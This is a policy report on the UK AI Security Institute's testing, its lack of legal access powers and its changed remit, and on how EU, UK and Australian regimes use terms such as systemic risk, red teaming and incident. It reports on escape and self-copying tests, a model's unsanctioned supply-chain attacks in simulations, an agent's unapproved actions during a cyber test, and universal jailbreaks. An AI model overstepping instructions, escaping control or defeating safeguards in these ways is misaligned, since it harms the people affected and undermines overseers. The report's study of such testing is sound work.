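The institute tries to examine a model before the public can use it, while the company can still fix what the testers find. The OECD lists tests both before and after release, on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. MLex reported that the institute tested 16 models in its first year (*UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). In October 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

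In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of testing. The government's factsheet on the report, *AI Security Institute* (2025), lists five areas of work: cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence on people.

Cyber tests are the easiest to score. Evaluators give a model a practice network or a piece of software with a known weakness and see whether it can break in. Models completed fewer than a tenth of the institute's apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025, and the models now being tested are much stronger.

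Evaluators cannot let a model help make a real pathogen, so the biology and chemistry tests use substitutes. Testers might ask a model to find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure, or check whether a novice with a chatbot can plan harmless work that needs the same skills. Success on these tests suggests the model could help an attacker, but the tests omit obstacles such as buying materials without attracting attention.

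To assess autonomy, the institute tests whether a model can carry out long tasks alone, including those it would need to escape its operators' control, such as copying itself to another computer. It also tests whether models overstep their instructions. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. The simulations show what the model will do under some conditions, but they provide little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

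Safeguard tests more closely resemble the work of an online-safety team. The testers pose as attackers and try to get past a model's refusals and filters. By the end of 2025, they had found a "universal jailbreak" in every system they had tested, meaning a method that defeats the refusals across a wide range of harmful requests. But the time they needed to find such a method rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models.

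Test results can depend on how much the testers spend. A model that fails at a task in ten minutes may succeed if it can run for a day and try many approaches. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute warned in a July 2026 research briefing that cheap tests could make the cyber risks of new models look smaller than they are. A well-funded attacker would not be limited to the tester's budget. The institute has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which helps with this problem but does not remove it.

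Testing dangerous abilities also carries some risk. During a routine cyber evaluation, an AI agent acted in ways the institute had not approved, and the institute published an incident report. On 1 October 2026, it described changes to the security of its testing and the work that remained.

### Who uses the results

The developer can use the findings to repair a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in October 2025 that they had worked with the British and American institutes to strengthen their safeguards (Whittaker, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*). But the developer decides what to repair and whether to release the model anyway.

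Ministers use the results as advice. In an open letter to business leaders about AI and cyber attacks, the UK government cited the AI Security Institute as its source of independent assessments. The institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026).

The institute publishes some findings about named models, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. It also gives away Inspect, its evaluation software, which several other national institutes have adopted. Because the institute needs companies to hand over their next models, it has some reason to be tactful about the current ones. The GPT-6 Astra result shows that the institute will still publish findings a developer may not like, but outsiders cannot tell what it has held back.

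The institute's findings have no legal force, unlike Ofcom's findings on X. If the institute finds that a model gives useful help with a pathogen, it can tell the developer and the government, but neither has a legal duty to act.

### Access without a legal right to it

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

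British ministers lobbied the companies and the US government, including at a gathering that the King hosted for AI developers in Scotland. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on 12 October that the administration had then withdrawn its request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. A company can release a model in less time than that, and the British government had no legal means of ending the interruption itself.

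The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, states that the institute "is not a regulator". The committee's MPs found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, hear about incidents, or get action when it disagrees with a company about safety. They listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of powers of access, a power to halt deployment, and an official definition of how much risk is acceptable. Without that definition, the institute would have no agreed threshold for calling a model too dangerous to release, even if it could demand access to every model.

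MLex's headline about the 16 models described those first-year tests as coming "ahead of statutory powers", but the powers did not follow. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan defended the voluntary system in August 2026 without ruling out legislation. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported that by September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

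The closest thing to a change in the law is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government tabled on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for the government to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. But Smith (2026), in the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the same clause as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and impose sanctions if they refuse. On Smith's reading, a developer could come under the bill because an energy company uses its model.

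Both accounts could be accurate. Ministers may intend a modest use of a broadly drafted power, and secondary legislation would then set its scope, as with section 216A of the Online Safety Act. But the bill is about cyber security and essential services, so it would be an odd basis for demanding a model in order to test its knowledge of pathogens. The MPs and Cavanaugh and Camilleri all wrote after the government tabled the amendment, and they still found that the institute had no legal power over access. As of early December 2026, no law appears to have given it one.

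Testing in the United States is voluntary too. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the American institute examine unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already had, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). By then the institute had completed more than 40 assessments. In August Fortune (2026) reported that the White House would share its new framework for vetting models only with the companies that might take part. Outsiders therefore cannot check its terms, whereas a British company can read Ofcom's codes and argue about them in public.

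### How the UK institute's remit changed

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the institute in 2023 with a very wide remit. It was to cover bias, misinformation and other harms to society, along with "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The agenda of the Bletchley summit had been narrower, leaving out both bias and misinformation.

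Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told MPs in *AI Security Institute* that the name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He named chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He added that these issues would be dealt with by other government programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing bias.

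The institute had never had power over what people may say online, so it had no speech-policing work to give up. The promise was probably a response to a suspicion, strongest in Washington, that "AI safety" was another name for censorship. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, saw the change as part of a British effort to fall in line with President Trump. The timing fits, because the UK and the US had both refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration earlier that week. Kyle gave a different reason, that the change matched what the public expected of such a body.

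Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. That was true of most of its testing but less true of its remit. Meyer points out that Sunak had asked the institute to look at social harms, and that it had invited grant applications on them, including on AI that manipulates public opinion or reinforces bias in transport and emergency services.

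Michael Birtwistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's scope. He said it was unclear whether anyone else would take on that work. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that ignoring such risks could turn the public against AI.

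Kyle partly answers this by referring to other programmes. But funding new ways to reduce bias is different from testing the newest models for it, with access that few other bodies have. If nobody in government does that testing, a model could pass every security test and still treat people unfairly when a public service uses it.

Khlaaf is the chief AI scientist at AI Now, an American research institute critical of the large technology companies. She welcomed the prospect of the renamed institute examining the dangers of using AI in defence. But she warned that superficial checks presented as security work could clear systems before they were ready, and that testing "must be insulated from industry partnerships". When the government announced the new name, it also announced a partnership with Anthropic on using the company's models in public services.

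An institute that needs a company's permission to begin testing will find it hard to stay independent of that company, although such a partnership does not prove that the institute is lenient with Anthropic. A legal right of access would do more for the institute's independence than any change to its name. The events of September 2026 strengthened Khlaaf's objection.

Some fears about the change were mistaken. Before Kyle's letter appeared, Meyer thought the institute no longer appeared to be working on AI that escapes human control. The letter raised the possibility of danger "from the models themselves". When an MP asked about loss of control a year later, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cited the institute's research. The simulations with GPT-6 Astra belong to the same line of work.

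The OECD, which collects information on national AI policies, describes the new remit as broader because it added cyber threats and hostile uses of AI. This overstates the change on cyber, which was already a concern at Bletchley, but Kyle did add a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The team's work covers fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also central concerns of the Online Safety Act, so the institute gained a formal interest in online harms when it dropped "safety" from its name.

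Ministers still use "safety" for both kinds of work. In his October 2026 speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) spoke proudly of banning AI-made intimate images and announcing a social media ban for under-16s, then turned to the AI Security Institute and the dangers of advanced models. He described his overall priority as "the safety of the British public".

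### The United States, the network and the institutes that kept the word

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kyle had stressed continuity, but Lutnick presented the new name as a break. In a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he said national security had been a pretext for "censorship and regulations" for too long. The centre would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on foreign influence through other countries' AI.

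The word "demonstrable" favours dangers that a laboratory can test for today. It could exclude loss of control over a future system, which a government would want to study before anyone could demonstrate it. Lutnick also told the centre to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation by foreign governments, a diplomatic task that the British institute does not have. This fits a wider US campaign against other countries' online regulation.

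The American institute continued its tests under the new name, and the agreements of May 2026 extended them to more companies. Lutnick's statement alone might have suggested that the institute would do less.

Governments had linked their institutes through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK chairs it, and its members include the US, the EU and France, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written question and answer in the House of Lords (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026). The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security". It describes what the members do, which probably makes it easier to accept for governments that disagree about the work's purpose.

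Japan, Canada, South Korea and Singapore all set up AI safety institutes and, unlike Britain and the United States, appear to have kept "safety" in their names. France chose a name with "sécurité" in it from the beginning.

The Australian government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, after the UK and the US had dropped "safety" from the names of theirs. The institute is meant to test advanced systems, follow emerging risks and support existing regulators, including eSafety, which keeps its own powers. If a companion app breaks the children's codes, eSafety, not the institute, can take the company to court, though the institute's technical staff could help show what the app's model does. The two bodies may therefore examine the same chatbot for different reasons.

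### Where the institutes still study online harms

The UK institute began working on child sexual abuse and fraud as forms of crime. Fraud is easier to test for. A tester can pose as a fraudster and ask a model to run a fake investment scheme, then measure how often it complies and how convincing the result is. Making a child abuse image is a crime, so a tester without legal authority cannot ask a model for one to see whether the filter works.

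The institute has also continued to study persuasion, under the heading of human influence. Hackenburg and colleagues, a team that included its researchers, published a study of political persuasion in *Science* in December 2025. Almost 77,000 people in the UK took part in three experiments, which involved conversations with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. The researchers compared people's opinions with and without a persuasive conversation.

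Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive versions filled their replies with factual claims, but the techniques that increased persuasion also tended to make those claims less accurate. The participants knew they were in a study and were paid to keep talking, so a chatbot would probably change fewer minds in ordinary life. The study is research on misinformation, one of the two social harms Sunak had named in 2023. In his letter, Kyle ruled out a focus on bias and freedom of speech but did not mention misinformation.

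The institute's work on emotional reliance is closest to the concerns of Ofcom and eSafety. For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its researchers surveyed a representative sample of 2,028 people in the UK. A third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year. About 8% did so every week and 4% every day.

The researchers also studied a large Reddit community of companion chatbot users during service outages. Complaints rose sharply, and some users described anxiety, poor sleep and other symptoms that resembled withdrawal.

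The survey shows that the habit is common, but not whether it is harmful. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may be lonelier because of it, or may have started because they were already lonely. The Reddit posts are closer to evidence of dependence, but they come from people attached enough to a chatbot to join a forum about it, and those who coped well with a breakdown had little reason to post. To separate cause from effect, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, or assign some to use a companion and others not to.

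Ofcom asked children about a similar habit in its 2026 survey. The two surveys' figures are not comparable, because the institute asked about a wider range of uses and did not limit its sample to children. Together they still suggest that emotional reliance is not limited to companion apps. Many people in the institute's survey used general-purpose assistants, whose underlying models the institute also tests to see whether they can help with cyber attacks and pathogens.

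## Terms that online-safety regulators and AI safety institutes use differently

EU law gives "systemic risk" two meanings, and OpenAI has to deal with both. The Digital Services Act (DSA) uses the term for harm that a very large website or app may do to its users and to society. The AI Act uses it for harm that comes from the abilities of a very capable model. OpenAI already had to consider the AI Act's meaning when the Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA in August. The designation was the first for an AI chatbot, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026).

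The two fields also give different meanings to "risk assessment", "red teaming", "safeguards", "safety by design" and "incident". A company can truthfully tell both a content regulator and an AI safety institute that it has done a risk assessment, even if it asked different questions for each.

### Two legal meanings of "systemic risk"

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | The design, functioning or use of a service | The "high-impact capabilities" of a general-purpose model |
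| Test for the heaviest duties | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | High-impact capabilities, presumed if training took more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Main risks to assess | Illegal content; fundamental rights; public debate, elections and public security; public health, minors, gender-based violence and well-being | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |

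The DSA does not define systemic risk. Article 34 of the Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), requires the largest services to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" such risks, including four listed groups. CMPF, a research centre on media freedom, notes that scholars generally take the term to mean risks that affect society at large. The number of users matters because the framework is for services with the widest reach and so the most potential to affect people, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026).

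The four groups are broad. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes a strong consensus that disinformation is one of the main systemic risks, although Article 34 does not mention it by name. The "illegal content" group can also grow without any change to the DSA. The European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) calls the DSA "content agnostic" because other EU and national laws define what is illegal. When a country bans a new kind of image, very large services have a new risk to assess there.

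The AI Act defines systemic risk in Article 3(65). The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies that build products on the model. For example, a weakness in one model can appear in hundreds of apps whose makers did not train it.

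*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold on other grounds. The threshold is an imperfect proxy for capability because better training methods can produce the same capability with fewer operations. *Recital 111* therefore says the threshold should change over time. The July 2026 amendment to the Act changed neither the threshold nor the definition.

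The four risks in the AI Act column come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they are meeting their duties. In the code, "loss of control" means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. "Harmful manipulation" means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Developers following the code should also look for other systemic risks, such as harm to public mental health and the generation of child sexual abuse material. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, notes that following such a code does not create a presumption that a company has complied with the law.

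In *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, Palumbo (2026) argues that the two meanings of "systemic risk" may differ very little in practice. The AI Act's list of protected interests looks exhaustive, but it includes "society as a whole", which could cover almost anything. The DSA refers to risks "in the Union" and the AI Act to effects "on the Union market", but Palumbo doubts that this wording matters much, because both laws rest on the EU's power to remove barriers within its internal market. Palumbo does accept that a model with few customers can pose a systemic risk under the AI Act, which could not happen under the DSA.

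Palumbo is right that the protected interests overlap, but the difference over customers is larger than Palumbo suggests. Karathanasis, in *AI Act and DSA*, treats it as the key distinction: the AI Act covers a model's intrinsic capabilities, and the DSA covers risks arising from a platform. A regulator judging reach needs to know how many people use a service, who they are and what they see, whereas judging capability requires testing the model, and the result would be the same if it had no users.

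### Models inside very large services

The Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act can both apply when a very large online service contains an AI model. Recital 118, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, says that the DSA's risk framework applies to such models. The corresponding AI Act duties should then count as fulfilled, unless significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover emerge and are identified in the model.

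This exception is hard to apply. Public security is on the DSA's list, so a company might argue that the DSA already covers help with a biological weapon, even if its DSA assessment never tested for it. The exception is also circular, because testing the model is the most likely way to discover a risk that the DSA misses, and testing is one of the duties the company wants to treat as fulfilled.

On the better, narrower reading, a duty "corresponds" only if the DSA has a similar one, as it does for assessing effects on elections. The DSA has no close counterpart to tests of whether a model can help a novice work with pathogens. A recital, which explains a law, also cannot override its articles, and the article that requires developers to evaluate the most capable models contains no exemption for very large services.

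The July 2026 amendment partly clarified the relationship by giving the Commission's AI Office sole power to enforce the AI Act's rules on AI systems that are, or are part of, a designated very large service. This changes little for ChatGPT, since the same article already covers products whose maker also built the model. It matters more where a platform uses another company's model.

Recital 32 of the amendment makes the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing these systems. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, and the Commission's DSA staff can ask for its opinion. But each side may use information obtained under the other law only if the company agrees. This protects a company from being fined under one law because of a document it handed over under the other, but it may also prevent two teams in the Commission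 from using each other's evidence about the same chatbot.

Recital 32 covers AI systems, meaning finished products, so it does not settle what happens to the separate duties on models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users to see guidelines on EU AI Act interplay*, reported that the Commission planned to publish guidelines on how the AI Act fits with platform law around the third quarter of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published them by early December.

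In a survey for the Commission's 2025 report, online services said that overlapping obligations under digital laws took up 15% to 30% of their internal legal and IT resources. The services have an interest in giving a high number, and the figure covers many laws besides the DSA and the AI Act. But regulators and civil society groups also told the Commission that they wanted clearer guidance on which law applies when.

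### Risk assessment

Under the DSA, a risk assessment is a document that a company writes about its own service. Article 34 requires the company to make it "specific to their services" and to consider how severe and probable each risk is. The company must finish the first one by the time its additional duties start and send it promptly to the Commission, as the DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* explains.

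Nineteen services published their first systemic risk assessments and audits under the EU's Digital Services Act in late 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) calls them an important step towards transparency, because the companies had never reported how their services might contribute to systemic risks. The UK's risk assessment is more tightly defined, because it starts from how likely users are to encounter particular kinds of illegal content.

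Assessment of a frontier model begins with what the model can do. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists model evaluations and adversarial testing among the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly reports results such as the share of apprentice-level hacking tasks a model completes.

Safety engineers would call many of these results part of a risk assessment. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, separates a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm, from a risk, which combines the probability of the hazard with its severity. In one of her examples, the hazard is a language model whose text disproportionately harms some groups. She rates its severity "critical" and its likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. A test showing that a model can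 plan dangerous laboratory work establishes a hazard and gives some indication of its severity, but it does not estimate how many people will attempt the work or how many of them have a laboratory.

Content regulators can often count how many children saw a kind of video, but find it hard to establish how much it harmed each child.

Khlaaf also argues that nobody can properly assess a general-purpose model without describing the conditions in which people will use it. Engineers do this for self-driving cars by specifying details such as the roads and weather a car should handle. A general-purpose model has so many uses that the list of possible harms becomes unmanageable. Her objection applies more to tests of bare models than to DSA assessments, which start from a particular service with known users and features. Vermeulen and Lemoine think a good DSA assessment should also examine how a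 model's design affects what people see, "from training data to output ranking". This would require AI evaluators as well as platform lawyers.

### Red teaming

In military exercises and cyber security, a red team plays the enemy. In a July 2024 paper, Ofcom described red teaming for generative AI as attacking a model to find out whether it will produce harmful content, and then adding protections against whatever the team finds. The paper was mainly for companies that might red-team their own products.

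The AI Security Institute also poses as an attacker, but it works from outside the company and measures how hard the attack was. For example, it reported how long its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak. Ofcom describes a successful jailbreak as the first step towards a fix, and the institute also treats it as a measurement that others can compare with the next model's.

Khlaaf includes red teaming among the techniques that AI researchers borrowed from security without always keeping the context that made them useful. Security specialists use it to protect a system from hostile people, but a product can cause harm when no one hostile is involved. A 13-year-old who asks a chatbot an honest question about dieting is not attacking it, so testers who only imitate attackers could miss the most common way for the chatbot to hurt a child. To find it, they have to behave like ordinary users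 and keep the conversation going.

The law can also limit who may do the testing, most obviously for child sexual abuse material. The EU's July amendment gives "red-teaming and evaluation activities" as an example of work that national law may permit to check whether a system complies with the new ban. A company still has to find out whether the country where its testers work permits this.

### Safeguards

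For an AI safety institute, a safeguard is something that stops a model from using an ability it has, such as training the model to refuse or a filter that checks its replies. The model may still have the dangerous ability, so the institute tests the safeguards separately from what the model can do in biology.

Online-safety law uses "safeguards" more loosely than AI safety institutes do. According to the Commission's 2025 report, the DSA sets "procedural obligations and safeguards" for when illegal content appears online. These include ways for the public to report the content and protections for the person who posted it, such as an explanation for its removal and a chance to complain. If a politician demands "stronger safeguards", a company could respond with a filter that reduces what people can say or see, or with a complaints process that may restore some of what was removed.

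Recital 12 of the European Union's July amendment gives examples of safeguards that could satisfy the ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images. They include data cleaning, refusal training and filtering, which come from AI development, and "notice and action mechanisms" from platform law, through which people report illegal material and the company responds. To count as adequate, the measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Elsewhere in the amendment, an article headed "Safeguards" uses the word for the rights of companies under investigation, including access to the AI Office's file.

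### Safety by design

eSafety has promoted "Safety by Design" since 2018 as an approach that puts users' safety and rights at the centre of how companies develop online products. The UK's Online Safety Act likewise aims to make services "safe by design". In both cases, design mostly means the features people use. A company might make children's accounts private by default, stop strangers from messaging them, or turn off a feed that never ends.

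The Bletchley Declaration calls for AI to be "designed, developed, deployed, and used, in a manner that is safe". Here, design covers how the developer made the model, what the model learned, and whether it reliably follows its operators' instructions. A privacy setting cannot remove a dangerous ability that a model acquired in training.

Khlaaf warns AI researchers against treating a system as safe because it does what its designers intended. A self-driving car can meet the ordinary requirement of getting into the correct lane before a turn but fail the safety requirement of not forcing another driver to brake sharply. Her paper is from March 2023, before any AI safety institute existed, but its point also applies to companion chatbots. One that holds a lonely teenager's attention for six hours may be working as its maker intended and still be unsafe.

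People in online safety are used to this problem, since a recommendation system can also do harm when it works as intended. AI developers have more experience checking whether a model's behaviour matches what they tried to teach it. A company designing a companion for teenagers needs to check both whether the model behaves as intended and whether the intended behaviour does harm. The EU's ban on intimate-image systems comes close to combining these checks, because its test for whether abuse was foreseeable covers a system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities".

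### Incident

Ofcom's 2024 letter to chatbot companies followed incidents that had already harmed or distressed people, such as the death of the American teenager. The AI Security Institute's 2026 incident report described an AI agent's unapproved behaviour during a cyber test, which the institute considered important because of what a similar agent might do elsewhere.

The AI Act's term "serious incident" is closer to Ofcom's usage. It covers events such as a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Commission, so they might have to report a teenager's suicide if a chatbot's advice contributed to it, even though many people associate the law with much larger disasters. It would be difficult to show that the model directly or indirectly led to the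 death.

Platforms handle so many harmful posts that a single one is rarely an "incident" in this sense. Regulators usually look for patterns, as Ofcom and the Commission are doing in their cases against X. An AI developer that counted only confirmed injuries as incidents would miss the unapproved behaviour that interests an institute, but counting every bad reply would overwhelm the institute with reports.

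### A child asks a chatbot about self-harm

Suppose that in January 2027 a general-purpose chatbot with web search and an image tool is available in the UK, the EU and Australia. It is a very large online search engine under the DSA, and its model is above the AI Act's threshold. A 14-year-old asks the chatbot about ways to self-harm.

In the UK, web search brings the chatbot under Ofcom's rules for search services, but it is uncertain whether those rules cover replies the model writes without searching. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries, so two children who ask similar questions might get replies that the law treats differently. In the EU, the company must consider harm to minors and to mental well-being in its DSA assessment, and the Commission can fine it if the assessment or its precautions are inadequate. In Australia, eSafety's code on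 self-harm material applies and may require the company to check users' ages or control the model's output.

All three regulators would want evidence about children who use the real product, including how many under-18s use the chatbot, how it replies to them over a long conversation, and whether it directs them to help. An institute might study the same conversations for its research on emotional reliance, but the British institute could not order the company to change anything.

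If a chatbot ends the conversation as soon as a child mentions self-harm, it produces no harmful content but also gives the child no help, so a refusal is not necessarily a good result in this case. Testers need people who know how to respond to a distressed teenager, because a filter's success rate is not enough to judge the chatbot's answer.

### An adult asks for a sexualised image of a real person

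If a chatbot makes an intimate image of a user's colleague, the strongest EU rule is the AI Act's ban, which the AI Office would enforce against the company. The ban's rules on use apply to "deployers", which excludes people acting privately, so the police would have to deal with the user under national criminal law.

To show that a general-purpose system breaks the ban, the AI Office needs evidence that people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without major technical changes, and that the safeguards are inadequate. Testers could try ordinary requests with photographs of consenting volunteers. They would also check how quickly the company fixed weaknesses that users reported. A single image obtained with great effort would be weaker evidence than a simple method that works repeatedly.

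The ban does not cover realistic images in which a person is partly undressed but no intimate parts are visible. Many of the Grok images showing people in "minimal attire" might therefore fall outside it, even though the people in them objected. Under the DSA, the Commission could still examine whether a very large service had assessed the risk of gender-based violence and harm to well-being.

In the UK, the user would commit a crime, but Ofcom could face the same limits as it did with stand-alone Grok. If the chatbot made the image without searching the web and users could not share it on the service, Ofcom might only be able to require an age check. Regulations under section 216A could close this gap, and the data protection regulator could ask what the company did with the colleague's photograph.

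### Someone asks how to make a pathogen more dangerous

This request is central to the institutes' work. Evaluators want to know whether the model gives significantly more help than a textbook or an ordinary web search, and whether its safeguards hold against someone determined to get past them. They need biologists to judge the answers, and they may keep the details secret. In the UK, the AI Security Institute can warn the developer and ministers. In the EU, the AI Office can enforce the developer's duty to assess and reduce the risk.

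Content regulators may have a role too. The UK's priority offences include collecting, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. A microbiology student and a terrorist could type the same question, so a company cannot always tell from one message whether it involves a crime. The case is much clearer if the user mentions a planned attack. Ofcom's rules on illegal content could then apply to the request because the chatbot returns search results, while the AI safety institute would still be interested in what information the model can produce.

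Ofcom's existing duties fit fairly well if the chatbot in this example uses web search to find an attack manual and repeats it. If the model works out a better method by itself, the reply may be more dangerous but may not count as search content. Section 216A would let ministers make rules for both cases, as long as the rules concern illegal content or help with a priority offence.

Other online-safety regimes also address part of the problem. Australia's standard on illegal material covers instruction in serious crime, and the DSA includes public security in its list of risks. The *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, a summary by Poland's communications regulator (UKE), says that the risks found on very large services include the sale of dangerous products such as explosives and chemicals. A marketplace that sells an ingredient and a model that explains how to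 use it could contribute to the same attack, but an assessment of one would provide almost no information about the other.

### Whether passing one test says anything about another

Good results on pathogen tests are weak evidence that a chatbot is safe for a child. The tests measure whether a model keeps refusing a skilled person who keeps trying, while a child may need a warm and careful answer to a single question. A company could make its weapons filter stricter without changing how the chatbot talks about food or self-harm.

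Repeated attempts also change what failure rate is acceptable. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a safeguard, somebody who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For self-harm advice, the company should worry about how many children ask, since even a rare failure will reach some of them. For a pathogen, it should worry about how many times one attacker can try, and whether anybody notices.

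Passing the image test is weak evidence that a chatbot will handle the other two requests well, because images often come from a separate model with its own filter, and a company can switch off that tool without changing the rest of the chatbot. Similarly, a chatbot that gives children excellent support might still make intimate images of their teachers.

Evaluators learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. If testers find a universal jailbreak while asking about pathogens, the company should assume that it may also work for instructions on self-harm, and should check whether it affects the image tool. The same weakness could therefore matter to Ofcom, eSafety, the Commission's DSA staff and the AI Office. If the AI Office learned of it from a document the company had provided under the AI Act, the Commission's DSA staff could use that document to enforce the DSA only with the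 company's agreement.

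## Who is responsible for which kind of safety, and where the answer goes wrong

Until July 2026, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) handled both online safety and AI. Andy Burnham abolished it in his first week as prime minister and gave the two briefs to different departments. Anyone asking the government whether a chatbot is safe now has to know which kind of safety they mean to find the right department.

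People can misjudge who is responsible by confusing one body with another, or by applying a rule about one risk to a different risk. A harm can also go unaddressed because each body thinks the other is responsible for it. Confusion between bodies is easy to find in the press and mostly harmless. Unaddressed harms are much more serious but usually have causes other than a misunderstanding.

### How Britain divided the work

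In May 2026 Kanishka Narayan was still "AI and Online Safety Minister" (Digital Watch, *UK committee urges stronger online safety protections*). On 20 May he told MPs that the government was making AI development responsible through the AI Security Institute, a growing industry of AI auditors, and regulation "at the point of use" (Westminster Brief). On the same day his boss, Liz Kendall, promised that proposals on protecting children online would come before the summer (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026).

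The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, sets out the new arrangement. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Online safety went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), along with telecoms and policy on misinformation. Science went to an enlarged business department.

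DCMS also took over responsibility for Ofcom and for the data protection regulator, which is investigating Grok. A structure chart that DCMS (2026) gave to MPs in September lists a unit called "Security and Online Harms", so the older word "harms" is still in official use. Most of the reorganisation restores the arrangements that existed before Rishi Sunak created DSIT in 2023.

The division is untidy, because the DCMS chart also includes a cyber security unit, a team for "Creative Industries and AI", and the Government Chief AI Officer. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) cites Tom Loosemore, a founder of the Government Digital Service, who put frontier technologies and "AI adoption and preparedness" under the business department. The Cabinet Office is responsible for AI adoption in the public sector, so the business department presumably covers adoption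 by companies.

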